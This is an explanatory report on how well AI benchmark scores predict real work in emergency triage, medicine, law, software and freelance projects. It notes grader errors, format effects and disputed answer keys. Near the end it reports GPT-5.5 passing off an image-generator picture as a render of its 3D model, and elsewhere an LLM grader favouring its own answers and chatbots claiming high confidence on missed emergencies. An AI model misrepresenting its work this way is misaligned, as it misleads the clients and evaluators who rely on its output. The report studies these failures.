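Many medical questions also have no single right answer. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency, and 50 clinicians rated the same cases. Two clinicians who judged the same case agreed 63% of the time. At least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level in only 62 of the 112 cases, and in 48 others they were mostly split between neighbouring levels.

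The choice of answer key changed the result. Measured against the researchers' own labels, the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, meaning they rated them as less urgent than they were. Measured against the clinicians' ratings, they under-triaged 8.1%. As a group, the chatbots would pass a 93% sensitivity threshold under the researchers' labels but fail it under the clinicians' ratings.

### Clues in the question

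A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a system may pick it because it often appears alongside descriptions of similar cases, without working through the case itself. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a Stanford study. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. A system that can solve the case should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

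All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three lost between 18 and 25 questions each. Every model had scored above 80% on the original questions, but three fell below the familiar 60% mark on the altered ones.

Scores may have dropped partly because the questions became harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a candidate must rule out every other option, and the study had no human comparison group to show how far doctors' scores would have dropped. Scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason before answering, dropped the least. All six models are also old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems. A hospital could easily repeat the test on a new one.

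A blunter check for questions with images is to remove the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with two sets of questions named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM set but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA set. A high score without images need not be cheating, since the text may describe the patient well enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually refused to answer, which is what a hospital would want even though it lowers the score.

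Gu and colleagues then changed other parts of these questions:

| Change | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, with image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

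The third row is the most informative because it shows that, without an image, GPT-5 beat chance only when the original wrong options were there. It may have memorised the published questions, or the options may have contained a hint, since test writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. The changes from reordering are small enough to be mostly chance. In the last row, GPT-5 still chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was using the images to some extent. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

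A single question with a blank image can show that a model is answering without using the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example from a set of chest-image questions, where the model is asked where a large mass is coming from. InternVL3-38B answered "the pituitary gland", which is in the head, when it received an unrelated image, and gave the same answer for a blank one. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a systematic version of this test, in which researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose from an image without attaching one, 200 times in each of five categories.

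### Changes in wording and repeated runs

Small changes to the instructions can also move a score. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on patients' messages alone, and again with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each possible answer, then averages the results. Adding the instruction raised the scores of 10 models, and the range rose from 31–50 to 47–63. A vendor's score therefore applies only to the instructions the vendor used.

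An LLM usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can give different advice in response to the same message. A system that is right 90% of the time on average may fail on the same tenth of cases every time, or it may fail one time in ten on every case. Running the benchmark once can't show which is happening. In the second situation, five patients who send identical messages would all get the right advice only 59% of the time. Some published scores, such as Codex's on MedQA, take a majority vote over several answers to each question, which hides this variation, but a patient normally gets only one answer.

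Developers can reduce the randomness in a system's answers, but the system may still repeat the same mistakes. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese descriptions of symptoms, found that near-deterministic settings made the answers more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged patients with warning signs. A hospital also cannot rely on the system to flag its doubtful answers. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots how confident they were, 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

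### Errors by the grader

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers exactly, but someone has to read and judge written ones. Researchers often give this job to another LLM, whose errors then become part of the score. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 98% of its right answers but also 40% of its wrong ones. The reported score is

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.864,

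so the system passes a gate at 85% that it should have failed.

Running the grader twice does not reveal this kind of error. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort written advice by urgency, and its three attempts agreed almost perfectly, but it agreed with two human coders only 81.6% of the time. The humans agreed with each other 82.6% of the time, so the grader was about as reliable as another person, and most of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. Rates of agreement between a grader and people should therefore be compared with rates of agreement among people. Hiding the correct label from the grader, as Hua and colleagues did, also helps because the label then cannot influence how the grader reads an ambiguous answer.

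### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Several of these problems came up together in the argument over Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies. That figure is based on four descriptions of asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis.

According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians set the correct urgency for each case using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The cases came in pairs, one with measurements such as laboratory results and one with only symptoms and history. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now. Its instructions were to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. According to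 Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 released cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they used only the basic version of each case, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They rewrote the cases as a patient might put them, and a physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency. They then varied the wording and the form of the answer:

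| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while the rate of under-triage tripled between the first row and the third. Much of that difference comes from how the two LLM graders converted free-text answers to letters. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders had to assign "today" to one or the other.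 One grader classified 3 of these 12 answers as D, and the other classified 6. Every free-text answer that they marked as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day.

The answer key is also in dispute. A physician reviewed 15 contested answers and always agreed with at least one of the graders about what each answer literally recommended. But the physician's own view of what the patient should do fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. The patient with asthma could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and the physician did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. This is one physician's opinion against that of the three who set the key, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

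The rerun shows that 51.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the letter format does not fully explain the original result. For asthma with measurements, ChatGPT Health answered C to 13 of the 16 versions, including the basic one. Given that basic version and the same instructions, the six other models answered D in all 12 runs. The most likely explanation for the difference is something in the product itself.

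Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the fairest comparison with their own figure is ChatGPT Health's result on the four basic versions, of which it under-triaged one. That result is weak evidence because it rests on one response per case. For asthma without measurements, ChatGPT Health answered D to only one of the 16 versions, the basic one.

The rerun does not affect other findings from the original study. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case but advised waiting. Its alerts for suicidal users appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they intended to harm themselves, and the rerun did not test those alerts. Other models also handled breathing problems poorly in the test by Xiao and colleagues, where Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 of the 50 high-risk questions and Grok 4.1 under-triaged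 11, both more than ChatGPT-5.5.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because neither study let the patient reply. But a system benefits from a conversation only if it asks the right questions. In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, when the right step was to ask for more information, models given the short instruction did so only 33.5% of the time.

### When the format fails a good system

Answer format can also lower a score. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models their own asthma emergency case, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage, but the rerun on the original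 cases showed the opposite on average, and the team withdrew the general claim.

Switching from multiple choice to free text can raise accuracy for one size of a model and lower it for another. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found that free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points for Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B. For the smaller model, changing which letter stood for which level of urgency alone raised multiple-choice accuracy to the free-text level.

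No standard correction can therefore convert a score from one format to another, so the test has to use the same format as the intended use. The triage assistant for the out-of-hours line gives nurses a flag, so a forced choice is a fair test of it. Users of ChatGPT Health read prose and can reply, so its test should score the prose and include patients' answers to follow-up questions. Those answers should be scripted in advance so that every system gets the same ones.

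### A procedure for the triage service

Before it trusts a score, the service can check the test as follows:

1. Take cases from its own records, never publish them, and forbid the vendor by contract to keep or train on them.
2. Have two clinicians set the correct urgency of each case separately, without seeing the assistant's answer. A third settles disagreements, and the service reports the score with and without the disputed cases.
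3. Write two or three paraphrases of each case, and have a clinician confirm that the urgency is unchanged. Add some messages with essential information missing, where the right response is to ask for it.
4. Run every version several times at the settings that patients will get, and report the worst result as well as the average. Repeats show how stable the assistant is, but they do not count as additional emergencies.
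5. If an LLM marks any answers, have two clinicians mark a random sample of them without seeing its verdicts. The grader should agree with the clinicians about as often as they agree with each other, and the service should check separately how many wrong answers it accepts.
6. Test the exact version that will go live, including its instructions and any search tools, and repeat the checks when any of these changes. The service should also confirm that the version will remain available: when Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat some failed trials from March, the supplier had already withdrawn two of their 15 models.

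## How well medical exam scores have tracked clinical performance

A score that passes all these checks is good evidence that a system can answer exam questions, but systems with higher scores may not do better clinical work. Researchers call how well an exam predicts later performance its predictive validity, and for human doctors they have tested it by comparing exam scores with patient outcomes.

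### Doctors with higher scores lose fewer patients

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) covers 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, with patients treated by 2,525 doctors who had attended medical school abroad. The doctors had all taken the USMLE's Step 2 test of clinical knowledge. After adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each additional standard deviation in score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk of death in hospital. A later Pennsylvania study, summarised in USMLE's *New Study* (2023), linked higher scores to lower mortality and shorter stays across nearly 200,000 hospitalisations.

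Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, looked at the exam that US internists take after residency, their supervised hospital training. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days of discharge. The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result does not simply reflect good scorers getting jobs at good hospitals. At 30 days, the difference in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, and exam scores were not linked to readmission.

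The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) reported similar figures for its newer open-book assessment, with 8% lower seven-day mortality and 5% fewer readmissions. ABIM has an interest in the findings because it runs both exams and employs Gray. The patients in the newer study were also treated in the two years before their doctors took the assessment, so the study did not test whether scores predict later outcomes.

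These percentages are relative. About 3.5% of the patients in Gray and colleagues' study died within seven days, so an 8% difference is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 stays. The average doctor in the study had 66 stays and two or three deaths, too few to identify a bottom-quarter doctor. The score is still useful to a licensing body because it decides on thousands of doctors at once. The difference would also matter for an AI system if scores predicted its performance equally well, because one system may advise on as many patients as hundreds of doctors see.

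### Why the link need not carry over to software

Every doctor in these studies had also completed the supervised training that licensing requires, which teaches skills a written exam cannot test, such as examining an abdomen or phoning a senior colleague in time. The studies therefore measure how much extra knowledge adds when doctors already have those skills, whereas an LLM can have the knowledge without them.

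Gray and colleagues also found that supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes. Seven-day mortality was 2.7% higher for patients of the highly rated doctors, a difference well within chance. This seems to count against this argument, but the ratings only compare doctors who completed supervised training, so they cannot show how patients would fare under a doctor who had skipped it. They are better evidence that experienced clinicians' impressions can be a poor substitute for a test, which is relevant to a hospital that wants to buy an AI system because its consultants like it.

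Knowledge and other skills also tend to go together in people. No student can memorise every published question, so a high scorer has usually studied a great deal of medicine, and much of that study is useful on the ward. But a developer can train an LLM on huge numbers of exam-style questions without its other abilities improving at the same rate.

### What 168 studies of LLMs found

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) made the largest attempt to measure the link for software. They started with 19,322 papers and kept 168 that each tested at least three LLMs on a clinical task, which gave them 702 results for 85 models on 195 tasks. For each task, they ranked the models by clinical result and by benchmark score, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They mainly used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and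 −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then averaged the agreement over tasks, giving larger evaluations more weight.

MedQA scores correlated with clinical performance at 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average, and with general benchmarks at 0.73. High scores on five medical benchmarks therefore add less evidence than they seem to, because a model that does well on one will usually do well on the others.

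Of the 15 benchmarks, MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was close behind at 0.54, as was HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. Most of MedQA's correlation probably reflects the models' general ability. GPT-4 is better than an early Llama model at nearly everything, so almost any test that separates the two will appear to predict clinical ability. If so, MedQA's medical content contributes little to its predictive power.

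Multiple-choice questions account for 66% of the study's "clinical" results, and 39% come from quizzes or board exams, so the study largely correlates one exam with others. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks taken from board exams, 0.54 for written patient cases, and 0.38 for general internal medicine, the specialty with the most tasks. The correlation with real clinical work is probably below 0.59.

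Some of the study's other weaknesses make the estimate less certain but don't clearly bias it in one direction. Published scores were missing for 42.4% of the model and medical benchmark pairs, and Kim and Yoon filled the gaps with estimates based on each model's other scores. When they hid known scores to test this method, the estimated scores were off by about two points on average. The typical task had only three or four models, and with three, two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in six. Some of the clinical tests had as few as 20 cases. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true link could also be stronger than the measured one. The search ended in January 2025, so the study leaves out the reasoning models released since then.

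### What 0.59 is worth at the gate

Taken at face value, the correlation can be converted into a success rate for a score gate. Suppose that exam scores and clinical performance jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*. The chance that a model with an above-median exam score is also above the median clinically is then

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = 0.59, that is about 70%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Of every ten systems that pass a gate set at the median, three would be below the median at the work itself. The chance varies with the kind of work:

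| Clinical work | Tasks | Correlation with MedQA | Chance that an above-median scorer is above median clinically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 59% |

The figures for treatment and for answering patients rest on very few tasks, but the order makes sense. MedQA questions are closer to choosing a drug for a described patient than to finding the date of a diagnosis in a long, untidy record, so a hospital buying software to search records would learn little from an exam score.

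Being above the median is a low standard. If only the best fifth of systems are fit for the use and the exam threshold admits the top fifth of scorers, the same model implies that about half of those admitted are fit, compared with 20% if a hospital picked at random. An exam is therefore a reasonable way to cut down a long list when candidates differ widely.

Candidates no longer differ widely, and a correlation shrinks when they don't. Suppose that selection narrows the spread of exam scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, while the relationship between score and clinical performance stays the same. The new correlation is

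*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the standard deviation of MedQA scores was 15 points among the models behind the 0.59 correlation, and is 3 points among the systems on a hospital's shortlist, all scoring in the nineties, then *u* is 0.2. The correlation falls to 0.14, and the 70% chance falls to 55%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, which is closer to the spread among today's best systems, the chance is 52%. The shortlisted systems may still differ a great deal in clinical work, but nearly all of that difference comes from things the exam does not measure.

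### Exam scores and harmful advice

The more recent *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 LLMs on real cases and measured the potential harm of their recommendations. The cases were 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Twenty-nine doctors rated how much harm would come from wrongly taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22% of cases and the best in about 9%. A program that offered only reassurance would have made such an error in 29%.

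MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with safety, which the benchmark measures by the number and severity of harmful errors. They correlated only with restraint (0.51), the tendency to avoid recommending actions of doubtful value. Safety was highest at middling levels of restraint, and 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Requiring a minimum MedQA score could therefore favour systems that cause harm by recommending too little.

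Safety did correlate with two other tests. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. Neither is a medical test, although the paper's abstract describes these as correlations with "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks". This fits Kim and Yoon's results for arithmetic and programming, where general ability predicted clinical performance about as well as medical questions did.

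The study did not detect a correlation between MedQA scores and safety. This is good evidence against a strong correlation, but the study could easily have missed a modest one. With 31 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.33 to 0.79, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same few families.

The models in the study varied widely in safety. On a subset of 30 cases, the best LLM scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internists working without AI, while the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. Hospitals have good reason to want to tell such models apart, but on this evidence MedQA is not a dependable way to do it.

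### Low scores on real clinical text

Critics of exam scores often compare high marks on exams with low marks on clinical benchmarks. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 92 on medical exams and 44.8% on a benchmark called BRIDGE, and concludes that even the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

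*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks range from picking out symptoms in a note to summarising a record. Each task has its own measure of success, and the overall score is the average of these measures, so a score of 44.8 does not mean that a model completed 44.8% of the tasks. Models may also have lost some points for reasons that had little to do with medicine. When the prompt included five worked examples, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples were chosen at random, so they probably helped mostly by showing what form the answer should take.

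A more basic problem with the comparison is that a gap between two averages reflects the tests' relative difficulty, while predictive validity depends on whether they rank the systems in the same order. If BRIDGE were twice as hard as MedQA but ranked every model identically, MedQA would be an excellent predictor of BRIDGE scores, and only the threshold would need to change.

In BRIDGE, most models that developers had tuned for medicine did no better than comparable general models. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, against 29.0 for the ordinary version. MedGemma 27B scored slightly higher than its general counterpart, 40.8 against 39.9, but the difference could be due to chance. Kim and Yoon also saw no substantial benefit from medical tuning among models of similar size. They suspect that the usual training material, exam-style questions and textbook passages, had fitted the models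 too closely to that kind of text. If they are right, vendors can raise exam scores by training for the exam without improving clinical performance, and the correlation between the two will weaken as more vendors do this.

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an LLM outperformed physicians on real emergency department records. This suggests that high exam scores reflect more than test-taking skill. But the study compared only one LLM with physicians, and testing whether exam scores predict clinical skill requires several models with different scores. The records also contained information that staff had already gathered by questioning and examining patients, which an LLM talking directly to patients would have to obtain itself.

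### Two rankings of the same tools

Hospitals increasingly have to choose between general LLMs and products built for clinicians. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. It covered two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and three general models. Besides MedQA, the researchers used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of simulated health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and 100 real queries that doctors had put to LLM. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives these results:

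| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items | Group on 100 real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | Higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | Higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | Higher |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | Lower |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | Lower |

The MedQA and HealthBench rankings correlate at 0.9, differing only in which model comes first, and the two products that did worse on real queries also have the lowest MedQA scores. But a pass threshold would have made poor use of this information. All five systems pass at 85%. A 90% threshold happens to separate those two products from the other three, but Claude passes with one question to spare and OpenEvidence fails by two. That gap of three questions in 500 corresponded to 14 points on HealthBench.

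Later the same month, physicians reached the opposite verdict on OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They asked 149 physicians in the relevant specialties to compare pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Gemini and Claude won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

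Both studies have possible sources of bias. OpenEvidence collected the data for the second one by emailing 12,000 physicians. Of these, 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those who did had an OpenEvidence account. Physicians without an account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's claim that the NYU researchers behind the first study had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and did not disclose this. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal's policies require.

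The grading method probably explains part of the disagreement, because the two studies also produced different rankings on HealthBench. In the NYU study, a panel of three LLMs graded the benchmark answers, and OpenEvidence came fourth of five. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to a sample of HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first. When LLMs judged the same pairs, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.20). The physicians were also biased. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's was the shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

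The questions differed as well. The NYU queries came from a hospital's own version of ChatGPT, which doctors may use for different purposes than a medical reference tool. Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. In a 2026 version of the NOHARM paper, clinical systems that look up medical sources outperformed general LLMs, but only the general models needed extra instructions to do their best.

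Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared under the same name in both comparisons. It had beaten OpenEvidence by almost eight points on MedQA, and doctors' ratings matched that lead in one study but not the other. A hospital choosing between the two would learn more by having its own specialists compare their answers to a few hundred of its doctors' questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. This would show only which answers doctors prefer, and neither study establishes whether those answers lead to better outcomes for patients.

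## Exam scores and professional work in law, software and freelance services

In medicine, researchers seldom have both an exam score and a work result for the same systems. Even Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59 relied mostly on quizzes and other exams for its "clinical" results. Work results are easier to get in software and freelance services, because researchers can ask people in the trade whether they would accept the finished product. The best-known exam claim comes from law.

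### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has a maximum score of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no documented basis for the 90th percentile. The figure does roughly match a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups:

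| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The examiners do not publish percentiles, so the last two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. (The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among those who passed.) The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the new estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

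GPT-4 would have met a score threshold whoever was right, since a system near the middle of those who passed has also passed. The written part is more of a problem because it is closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4 did worst on it but made up the difference with strong multiple-choice answers. Requiring a minimum score on each part, as the Korean medical exam does, guards against this. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 but questioned how the original researchers had graded the written part, where it scored 140.

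Even a sound score would be weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could practice law. The exam tests general law rather than the law of any particular state, and GPT-4 had learned from so much legal text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, concludes that a single pass offers limited insight into how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its percentiles are only of historical interest, but buyers should still ask which professionals were in the comparison group when a vendor claims to beat 90% of them.

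### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the software.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes by five models, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

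The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted the first time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The Wilson interval for the human rate runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the model in this example between 43% and 63% of the human level.

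Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or did not solve the problem. The tests could not separate models that differed in these respects. Of the 95 problems in the sample, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the two Claude models' code. Hospitals have the same difficulty comparing shortlisted systems that all score in the nineties on MedQA.

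Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this in a small sample of failed changes and found it in only one of 27 problems. In METR's sample, then, the larger error was accepting code that maintainers would reject.

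The comparison disadvantaged the models in one way, because each had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A single attempt is the relevant test for someone deciding whether to let an agent merge code unsupervised, but it understates how well an agent would do if someone reviewed its work and returned it for revision.

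Reviewing and correcting also take time. In METR's earlier trial, published in 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it has measured how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, and the latest in the merging study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

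### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can change in a year. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least two evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

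In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupt or empty files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The 95% intervals are roughly 1% to 5% for Manus and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2, so chance in the selection of projects cannot explain the rise.

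Better models are only part of the explanation. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports limits of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It also reports that models had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. A buyer who runs Fable 5 without these aids should expect a lower success rate.

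Whatever the causes, a plan for late 2026 based on the 2.5% figure would have been badly wrong. The gap METR measured between passing tests and having code accepted may also have narrowed, and the medical gaps found with models from 2024 and 2025 may have too. That is a reason to repeat those studies, but a buyer cannot assume that the gap in one kind of work has closed because the gap in another has narrowed.

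The newest models rank differently on different tests of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's rate. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 keeps a slight lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two other benchmarks in which a judge rates finished work. The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer.

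### When the grader cannot open the file

Human evaluation of these projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, of whose work people had accepted 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

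The judge still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It would be useful for choosing between two agents, but dangerous for applying a score threshold, where the absolute score matters. Even if the judge accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that people had accepted, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted was unacceptable.

One floor-plan project helps explain why. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which automated judges are still poor at. An empty file is far easier to catch, so as agents improve, the remaining failures may take more skill to find.

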